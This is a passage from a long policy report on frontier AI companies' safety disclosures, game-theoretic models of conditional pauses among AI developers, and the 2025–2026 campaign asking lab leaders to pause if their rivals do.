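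PauseAI's protest contributed little to the long report of June 2025, since Google had already promised it in May. PauseAI is more likely to have influenced Google's decision to give AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The organiser notes that this access came a couple of months after the letter but does not claim that the letter caused it. Google might have given access anyway, as it was on good enough terms with AISI to announce an expanded partnership in December. The letter probably made another late report more embarrassing for Google, but it did not prevent the gap over Deep Think a few months later.

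The release of Gemini 4 Argon showed a further problem with defining deployment. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was releasing the model only to a limited group. The first users included selected cyber defenders, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). This release would not count as deployment under the letter's definition, so even a company that had accepted all three requests would not yet have had to report. Staged releases are often safer, but they also delay when the public learns about the risks.

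### Are companies disclosing more?

Transparency appears to have fallen overall, at least until the end of 2025. The best measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They score each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses about how it builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. The highest scores among the ten companies in the first edition ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

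The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), covers thirteen companies. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Most of the largest developers scored in the middle.

The fall partly reflects changes in the index, since Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Participation also varied, with seven companies submitting reports on their own models and the researchers compiling them for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. An 18-point fall still casts doubt on the idea that disclosure becomes routine once companies start.

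The race does not seem to explain most of the variation in companies' transparency scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the variation mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and finds little sign of industry-wide incentives for or against it. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses score much higher, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. IBM's high score suggests that a company can publish a lot, but IBM is not racing for the frontier and has less to hide from rivals.

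The index is also a poor guide to safety. Many of its indicators cover matters such as training data and environmental impact. IBM, the top scorer, had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

### Has anyone acted on what companies published?

Disclosure reduces risk only if it changes what someone does. A regulator might block a release, a customer might choose another model, or a company might fix a problem because it will have to report it.

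OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest example of exposure quickly changing a company's conduct. But a journalist had to obtain the documents because OpenAI had not published them. OpenAI also only had to change a contract, which took nothing away from its work on models.

Published safety results have a weaker record. No developer is publicly known to have moved a release date because of something in a published safety report. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in its older set of hacking tests, but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. This put the model above an alert threshold, which Google sets below the level it considers dangerous, and the company kept its safeguards in place. The safety framework worked as it should, but Google made the decision before outsiders could read about it. AISI's earlier access to Gemini 3 Pro is more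 promising because it allowed a government body to test the model before release and may have followed from public criticism.

Customers do not seem to be pressing developers for better safety reporting either. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* sharply criticizes Google's thin safety reporting and collects users' opinions of the model. The users discuss its coding, mathematics, personality and reliability, but none gives the missing safety details as a reason to switch. This is a small sample of enthusiasts, and a bank or hospital may be more careful. Still, it fits the pattern that buyers of frontier models choose largely on capability.

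In December 2025, some of the British MPs who signed the letter spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had helped to organise. The debate could not itself change the law. PauseAI UK then began proposing amendments to a cyber security bill, including one to create a way of telling AISI about attacks that use AI in new ways. Campaigners for disclosure have had more success in California, where SB 53 now makes some disclosure compulsory.

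Disclosure may do more than the public record shows. A company that must publish a test result has to run the test, and staff may fix a weakness to avoid describing it, which nobody outside would see. Still, if published findings regularly changed releases or safeguards, there should be at least a few clear examples after three years of reports.

### What companies leave out

The main weakness of a voluntary report is that the company chooses what to include. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that readers should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. If a step is missing, readers must rely on the company's judgment.

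According to Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels. Google concluded that this rating was below its danger threshold and matched the results of its own tests. The report does not name the testers, so a reader cannot easily check that conclusion with them.

Google had also changed how it measures risk. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under an updated framework that Google considered better matched to real-world harm. Google disclosed the change, and it may well be an improvement. But the two results are hard to compare, and Google, which wanted to release the model, chose the new measure itself.

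Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), external reviewers receive a Risk Report with almost no redactions and publish their own assessment, including whether the public version hides anything material to their disagreements. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. A reviewer could tell the public that a reassuring report rests on weak evidence without revealing that evidence.

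Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews, but it is required to commission one only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research is dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. Reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, at about the same time as the board, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could influence the next decision more easily than the one under review.

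Employees are the other check, because Anthropic must share each unredacted report with at least 200 of them. Hiding a serious risk from the public would therefore require many people to keep quiet. Until July 2026, the company had promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance. They now receive one with minimal redactions, a change the company said was due to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. An employee who thinks the public version is misleading can complain internally or voice a safety concern in public, but the RSP does not protect employees who reveal redacted text as evidence.

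## When can a promise that depends on rivals change what a developer does?

Unlike most transparency demands, a promise that depends on rivals could change when developers build their models. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when a developer would act on such a promise.

### Two developers, two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or pause. The table shows how good each result is for one of them, counting profit, influence and the risk of disaster together. The numbers are invented for illustration.

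| What the developer does | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Races, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |

In the assurance game, a developer prefers a shared pause (worth 3) to racing alone (worth 2), perhaps because the race is dangerous even for the winner. It gets 1 if both race and nothing if it pauses while its rival races. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is more than one half. A promise that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would lead a purely selfish developer to stop racing.

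In the prisoner's dilemma, if a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always 1 more than pausing. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will pause gains by racing. A promise can work here only if rivals can detect a breach and make it unprofitable, for example by racing again.

Martin and Axios both called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, but the labs' leaders have described something closer to an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), take it to suggest that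 each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals do. The exchange is weak evidence of that preference, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to think it was willing to pause.

Which game developers are in depends largely on how dangerous the race is and how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the states think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with the prize, they both race, especially when neither is far ahead. If they expect more harm, a shared pause and a shared race can both be stable, as in the assurance game. If they expect enough harm, both pause. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a pause becomes stable at a lower level of expected harm. Two of the paper's seven authors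 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which supports a ban on superintelligence, but the paper says there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

Companies that care only about profit face a similar choice in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The result depends on four quantities:

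- *h*, a measure of how quickly disaster would arrive in an all-out race;
- *q*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development;
- *a*, the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capabilities;
- *b*, the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capabilities grow.

If *h* is below (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*), firms that start level cannot sustain pacing (developing no faster than safety research allows). If *h* is above (1 − *q*)*a*, pacing is stable and an endless race is not. Between these values, both are stable and the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. For example, if *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *q* is one half, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research makes the technology safer and also lowers both limits, which makes a slowdown easier to sustain. The middle range widens as *b* grows, so trust matters over a wider range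 of dangers when rivals' progress hurts more.

### How many rivals can a pause include?

A pause that a single hold-out can spoil becomes more fragile as the number of developers grows. Suppose each rival keeps its word with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.66 with four rivals, but only 0.39 with nine. If a developer in the assurance game still needs a chance of at least one half, it will pause with up to six rivals and race with seven or more. Each company that signed the Seoul pledge had nineteen fellow signatories, which would put the chance at 0.14.

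Small gains in each rival's reliability can greatly raise the chance that all of them comply. With nine rivals, raising each one's probability from 0.90 to 0.93 brings that chance above one half. The calculation is too pessimistic if seeing some rivals stop makes a developer more willing to stop too. A developer that refuses to pause also undermines the pause only if it could catch up before the pause ends. A demand is therefore easier to accept if it depends on the few developers near the frontier instead of the whole industry.

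### How quickly must rivals notice cheating?

Suppose a pause lasts twelve months and developers receive the prisoner's dilemma payoffs every month. A developer that keeps its word gets 3 a month, or 36 in total. One that secretly races from the first day gets 4 a month until its rivals notice and start racing too, and 1 a month afterwards. If they notice after *d* months, it gets 4*d* + (12 − *d*), or 12 + 3*d*. A developer therefore gets more by cheating from the start than by keeping its word only if its rivals take more than eight months to notice.

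This makes detection look easier than it is. If rivals took two months to notice cheating, a developer could keep its word for ten months, cheat for the last two and earn 38, because its rivals would have no time left to respond. Developers have less reason to cheat near the end if they expect to renew the pause, because a developer that cheated would then lose the benefits of later pauses too.

A winner-take-all prize also shortens the limit to the time a developer needs to gain a winning lead. If three months of secret work gave a developer a lead that no one could close, its rivals would have to discover the work within those three months, because resuming the race later would achieve nothing. Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that the commercial prize is not yet winner-take-all, but recursive self-improvement could change that if a slightly better model made it much faster to build the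 next one.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out the longest detection delay at which pacing can hold. In their model, firms see a rival's new capabilities only when it deploys them. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a firm that races unnoticed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps it when its rival responds. When the danger is low, firms cheat however short the delay. At moderate danger, pacing holds up to a maximum delay. At high danger, it can hold with any delay because racing ahead is too risky even for the firm that cheats. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

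### Promises that wait for each other

Developers may fail to pause even when all of them want to. If two developers each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can race forever without breaking their word, because neither has to stop first.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model this problem formally. Each firm would like the other to stop first, and finds out only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Each is also unsure whether its rival would ever stop. With very little trust, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

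Up to a point, faster news that a rival has stopped can make a joint stop harder to achieve. In one of the model's numerical examples, each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop, but disaster is so likely that even this chance can be enough to justify stopping. Counting the model's time in years, the two firms can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. With faster news, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmation, so the agreement fails. Stopping first in the hope that the rival will follow is worthwhile only when news arrives within about seven months. The figures depend on invented inputs, but they show why better monitoring does not necessarily fix a promise under which each developer waits for the other.

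The solution is to write a promise that takes effect once enough other developers have made the same promise. A developer can sign it while still racing, because it depends on the others signing rather than stopping. When the last required developer signs, all the promises bind at once, so nobody has to stop first. Protesters demanded a conditional pause from developers in 2026, but their request to stop if the others "do the same" could mean either that the others must stop first or that they need only promise to stop.

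Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, show how conditional promises could work between countries with different offers. In their example, country A passes a law offering to cut a tonne of carbon for every two tonnes cut globally, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D then each pass a law offering to cut 8 billion if global cuts reach 30 billion. Without A, the other three would reach only 24 billion and owe nothing. With A, the total is 34 billion, so every condition is met and all four laws become binding without a treaty. Cutting nothing would also be consistent with all four offers, so the mechanism includes a rule that selects the largest set of cuts consistent with them.

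The National Popular Vote compact among American states uses the same idea. Each state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national presidential vote, on condition that enough other states make the same commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites the compact and notes that a set of one-sided conditional promises can be equivalent to a joint agreement, and that a conditional commitment can overcome a prisoner's dilemma where an unconditional one cannot. But the promise has to be binding. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations and accept that countries might need monitoring and sanctions. A promise that takes effect automatically can start a pause, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma would still be tempted to cheat afterwards.

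### Assurance contracts and the ozone treaty

An assurance contract is an agreement that binds only if enough people join. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that needs to build a dike. Someone who works on the dike alone wastes the effort and ends up with −100. If everyone helps, each person gets 900, but someone who stays at home while the others build it gets 950. People may therefore refuse to help because they doubt that others will join, or because they hope to benefit without doing any work.

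If the mayor announces that work will start only if everyone agrees, both reasons to refuse disappear. Nobody can waste effort alone, and nobody can benefit by refusing, because one refusal cancels the project. But nobody signing is still a stable outcome. If signing has even a small drawback, such as a walk to the town hall, anyone who expects the others to refuse will stay at home. For an AI developer, that drawback might be alarming its investors.

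Tabarrok therefore proposed paying everyone who signs if too few people do. Someone who expects the contract to fail signs to collect the payment, while someone who expects it to succeed signs because refusing would make it fail. If the contract requires everyone to sign, signing is the best choice whatever the others do. The idea has since worked in laboratory experiments by Tabarrok and two colleagues, according to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

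Few funders could offer a cash payment large enough to interest a frontier developer. But the reward only has to outweigh the drawbacks of signing, which may be small until the promise takes effect. Public credit for early signers might be enough to persuade developers to sign, though it would not make them keep their word.

A threshold below full membership prevents any one company from vetoing the pause, but brings back the temptation to stay out. In Tabarrok's model, exactly the required number of people sign and the rest benefit for free. If a pause needs three of five leading developers, the two left outside would benefit for free and could also take the lead.

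The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set a threshold based on the ratifiers' share of consumption as well as their number. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, at least eleven states or regional organisations had to ratify it, and together they had to account for two-thirds of estimated global consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The treaty would enter into force 90 days after they met these conditions, or on 1 January 1989 if they met them before then. Enough ratified in time for it to start on that date.

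A pause could similarly take effect only once developers that control a stated share of the computing power used to train frontier models have joined, so that small companies alone could not trigger it. But two-thirds would probably be too low. Cutting two-thirds of ozone-damaging chemicals helps a lot even if the other third remains, whereas one capable developer outside a pause can keep the race going. The threshold needs to cover every developer that could reach the frontier during the pause.

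### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

Developers need some information about each other to maintain a pause, but an early model of the AI race suggests that such information can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

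The teams might know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The first case is the easiest to solve. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about causing a disaster.

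The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1. An *e* of 1 means that a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

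In this model, the outcome is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead but cuts corners if a rival is close behind. Knowing everyone's capability is usually less safe than knowing only one's own, though it can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. When luck also matters, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, because rivals that discover a wide gap compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. The original warning about information is therefore much less general, but it still applies to a close race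 for a winner-take-all prize.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer whose warning about a dangerous capability also hints at its own progress, so a rival may speed up even though it believes the warning. In the model, developers with the most valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. As some evidence that developers respond to such hints, Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Warning can still be worthwhile, but a developer whose only reward is a lower risk of a shared accident will warn only when that benefit outweighs the danger of speeding up its rival.

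A developer that promises to pause if its rivals do needs to know whether they have stopped, which is different from knowing how capable they are. An inspector could confirm that a developer has started no large training run without revealing how good its unreleased models are. That would give its rivals the assurance they need with less of the information that might make them race. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot show the benefit of detecting cheating, because its teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to a rival's choice.

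### What a demand must specify

A developer can sign a vague conditional promise and carry on as before. The illustrative wording below shows how a demand could close the main gaps.

| What to specify | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Who counts as a rival | Every developer on a named list, which an independent panel updates to include any company that could reach the frontier within six months |
| What must stop | Training models above a stated amount of computing power, and using unreleased models to build their successors |
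| What evidence suffices | Monthly confirmation from an inspector that all signatories have accepted in advance |
| When it starts | On the same day for everyone, 30 days after the last required developer signs |
| When it lapses | After six months unless signatories renew it, or when the inspector confirms a serious breach that the developer has not corrected |

The list of rivals should depend on the length of the pause. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar pledge for individual researchers, who would stop work on capabilities for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab signed. It suggests seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. One reader estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need xAI to take part. A two-month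 pause might need fewer participants. A condition that covers "every AI company" would let any start-up block the pause.

The stop has to cover developers' internal work as well as their releases. Otherwise, a developer can spend the pause building a lead in private and release a much stronger model on the day it ends. The stop should still allow safety research, as the researchers' pledge does by letting signers move to safety projects. The boundary will be hard to draw when the same experiment could make a model both safer and more capable.

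Someone other than the developer needs to judge the evidence that its rivals have stopped, because a developer that decides for itself can always say it is not convinced. The judge also needs to tolerate some error. Suppose an inspector checks each of four rivals every month and wrongly reports a breach in 2% of checks. If the first report ended the pause, the pause would have only a 38% chance of lasting a year even if everyone complied. Requiring a second check before anyone resumes would prevent most of these failures, but would give a rival that really was cheating more time.

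A common start date means no developer has to go first, though a long notice period would encourage developers to speed up before the date arrives. Signing should also carry little risk until then. The researchers' pledge would keep names secret until enough people had signed, publishing only the number of signatories at each lab without naming the lab. Companies could similarly deposit signed promises with a trusted third party, so that none of them would look weak if the others refused.

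The rules for leaving matter as much as the rules for joining. A developer is unlikely to sign if it can never withdraw, but if it can withdraw overnight, its rivals have to keep preparing to race. A developer could leave without gaining a head start if it had to give public notice and every developer could resume on the day the notice expired.

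## What happened when campaigners asked developers to pause if their rivals pause?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, a small group of campaigners repeatedly asked the heads of leading AI companies to commit to pausing if their rivals did. Some leaders spoke favourably of slowing down together, and Anthropic wrote that it would expect to join a pause if its rivals could be shown to have stopped. No company made the promise the campaigners wanted. By the autumn of 2026, the campaigners were asking governments to halt development instead.

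### A hunger strike and two marches

The campaign began in September 2025, when Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, days after Guido Reichstadter began one at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Trazzi asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt its work on frontier models if its major rivals agreed to do the same.

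Trazzi then organised two marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. The table shows how the demand changed and includes two later protests that the group held or joined.

| Date | Target | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Halt frontier development if "all the other major AI companies agree to do so" | Trazzi's hunger strike |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Commit to "pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same" | Up to about 200 |
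| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Halt work on stronger models "if every other major AI company (and China) does the same" | Low hundreds |
| 17 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, San Francisco City Hall | The city should declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, as part of a national walkout | "Freeze AI Now" | About two dozen in San Francisco |

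Turnout at the March protest is uncertain. The event page by Stop The AI Race (2026) lists 189 people as having gone, but that number counts online sign-ups. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

The 2025 wording only required rivals to agree to stop, so all the promises could have taken effect together. The 2026 wording required rivals to do "the same", so a developer could reasonably wait until they had actually stopped. The organisers' first page for the second march, which they had planned for June, repeated the March wording. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) added China in an announcement four days before the march. Another version in use that day asked for a pause if every other major lab in the world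 "credibly" did the same, but didn't explain what evidence would be credible.

### Why the organisers attached a condition

Other campaigners asked for much more. Stop AI, another Bay Area group, wants to end the AI industry, according to SFist (2026). PauseAI wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding international treaty, as its supporters explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A developer that believes it is in a race will refuse to shut down alone, and it can tell anyone who wants a treaty to ask a government.

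A conditional pause is harder to refuse because the developer can't object that its rivals would carry on. If it still refuses, it has to give another reason, such as doubting that anyone could check on its rivals or not wanting to stop at all. The demand is therefore a fair test of whether the race is what prevents a company from stopping.

In March the organisers also cited remarks that Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made at Davos two months earlier, and asked the other companies' leaders to match them. Trazzi saw public agreement as a first step. Once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, he told Campbell's station, "we can enforce this pausing of AI".

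The condition attracted at least one person who would otherwise have stayed at home. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July march because its demand was a real objective that companies could conceivably meet. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) says that a march against AI in general would not have had the same appeal. A commenter on LessWrong was also willing to march for the one-sentence demand without sharing the values of every group involved.

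Supporters also hoped to attract the companies' own staff. One appeal before the July march told employees that they would be supporting something their employer had already endorsed in principle, and suggested that they bring colleagues so that no one would stand out. It is unclear how many employees came. Thirteen groups took part in the march, and the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quoted, expected about half the crowd to come from groups such as opponents of data centres. Those people had their own reasons to protest, so the condition that rivals also pause probably did little to attract them.

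### What the leaders answered

Hassabis came closest to saying yes. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

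Hassabis's remark was about what he would argue for. He did not say that Google DeepMind would stop, and its owner, Alphabet, might not go along with him. In July, according to Semafor, he suggested a different plan, in which a US standards body would receive new models 30 days before launch and the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. Under that plan, a dangerous test result would trigger the slowdown, whether or not any rival had offered to stop.

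Amodei was more guarded in a separate session at Davos, which he shared with Hassabis. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer forecast of when AGI would arrive, and wished the world had five to ten years. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with them. He argued that if the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and said he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

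The organisers made Amodei sound more willing to pause than he does in the World Economic Forum's transcript. They wrote that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race, but left out his point about chips. In the transcript, he argues for export controls and never offers to pause.

Still, Amodei had become somewhat more open to slowing down. In a 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called a pause "just not possible" and preferred measures that slowed the technology little or not at all. By September 2026, he was proposing a slowdown in stages, the last of which would include China.

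Amodei has reason to worry about OpenAI as well as China, and a condition that covers every major lab includes OpenAI. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that cooperation on AI needs trustworthy actors, and he gave distrust and dishonesty as reasons for having left OpenAI, according to the summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave no direct answer that is publicly known. Trazzi messaged him on 25 March to ask for his position. About a month later, Altman published a post predicting periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Trazzi first described Altman as asserting that a pause might be necessary, but softened this after a reader objected that the post never mentioned a pause. In July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI,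 Axios reported.

Elon Musk is not known to have answered the demand, and the organisers dropped xAI from the July route. According to Fortune, he proposed in August that rival labs review each other's models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort. Such reviews could delay a release, but a developer could keep training its next model in the meantime.

Anthropic came closest to making a written commitment. In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the company, wrote that a credible pause would need systems for verifying that developers around the world had stopped. If such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The institute also said it would research and help build those systems, which it can do without waiting for anyone.

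This passage is better drafted than the campaigners' own text in one respect, because a company far behind the frontier could not block the pause. But it states only an expectation, which binds nobody, and it sets no standard for when verification is good enough. Trazzi had made the first criticism before the July march, when he wrote that "expects" from a chief executive "isn't actually committing". Anthropic had also dropped an earlier commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and the clause in OpenAI's charter that the organisers liked to cite is about giving way to a rival that is close to AGI. No developer has adopted the campaigners' demand in writing.

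### Did the protests move anyone?

Trazzi's comment about "expects" implies that by July 2026 some leaders had shifted their language but none had committed. The evidence that the protests caused this shift is weak and rests mostly on timing.

Hassabis endorsed a shared pause four months after Trazzi asked him to, which suggests the request may have influenced him. But he was answering a question from a journalist, Chang, and nothing shows that the hunger strike prompted her question. Altman's post came a month after the March protest. Trazzi himself noted that the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman was starting at the same time, which gave Altman another reason to sound responsible. Anthropic published its statement in June in a post about AI that improves itself, a subject the company had its own reasons to worry about.

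Pressure from inside the companies was much larger. Several times as many people signed the employees' petition that July as joined the march. In September, Amodei and Altman called for governments to help slow development, days after staff at both companies had publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. The marches may have made it easier for employees to speak up, but no leader is known to have cited them as a reason for changing position.

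The campaigners then changed their approach. Trazzi said the US government had not responded to Amodei and Altman, so the group would ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to step in. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported that about two dozen people came. In October the group partnered in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, whose headline demand does not mention rivals. *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (KQED, 2026) reported rallies in 50 US cities and on college campuses, including one in San Francisco where about two dozen people protested and a Stop the AI Race organiser spoke.

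The September and October turnouts fit Sloan's view that a narrow demand helped attract people, though a weekday protest called at two days' notice will draw fewer people than a Saturday march with a band, whatever their demands.

### Is agreeing free?

Many critics think the condition makes the promise worthless. The anonymous commentary site aitwerp called conditionality "the architecture of never stopping", since a leader who expects rivals to continue can make the promise and keep developing. Musk's record supports this criticism. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, said that June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*), and announced xAI the following month.

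Supporters reply that public agreement would show each leader what the others would accept. This matters if several would like to stop but each believes the rest would refuse. Even a critic of the London hunger strike granted that a statement from Hassabis would help communicate his position, though it would not serve as a commitment. How much it would help depends on whether rivals believe it. A remark by Altman in an interview is unlikely to reassure Amodei. A signed promise with inspections would be more convincing, because a company that meant to cheat would be reluctant to let inspectors in.

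No company has agreed, which would also be odd if agreeing had no downside. One explanation is that a public promise can alarm investors before it takes effect, and would give employees and politicians something to quote when rivals began to show interest. Amodei said in the 2025 interview that he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me" for proposing even slight restraint. A more mundane explanation is that refusing had no downside either, because a company can safely ignore a couple of hundred marchers. Both are probably true, and the second suggests that the demand has not yet had a proper test.

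The hold-out problem is more serious. SFist pointed out in March that a pause by every major company would have to include all the Chinese ones, which it thought impossible. In July Hajdari (2026) reported for Euronews that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down, and that China had spent the year closing the gap and building a rival body for AI governance. Naming China answered the objection that American developers raise most often, but it also let them leave the decision to a government that was not taking part in the discussion. "China" is also vague, since it could mean a promise from the Chinese government or from each Chinese developer.

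A narrower condition would be more likely to be met. One version is Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier". Amodei's remark about chips suggests another, in which the leading American developers pause together for as long as export controls keep Chinese developers some distance behind. The campaigners could have asked Amodei and Hassabis to commit to that on the spot, since Amodei had just said he was confident they could work it out. A refusal would have been informative, because competition with China would no longer have explained it.

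Other critics objected to what the demand left out. SFist noted that the organisers had not said clearly what they wanted a pause to accomplish. Unless the demand states a purpose or an end date, a chief executive cannot tell whether agreeing means stopping for six months or twenty years. The critic of the hunger strike thought the companies would probably never stop unless the US government told them to, and asked why Trazzi did not urge Hassabis to lobby for a government order instead. A year later the campaigners largely agreed, as did some of the chief executives.

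### A pledge for researchers instead of companies

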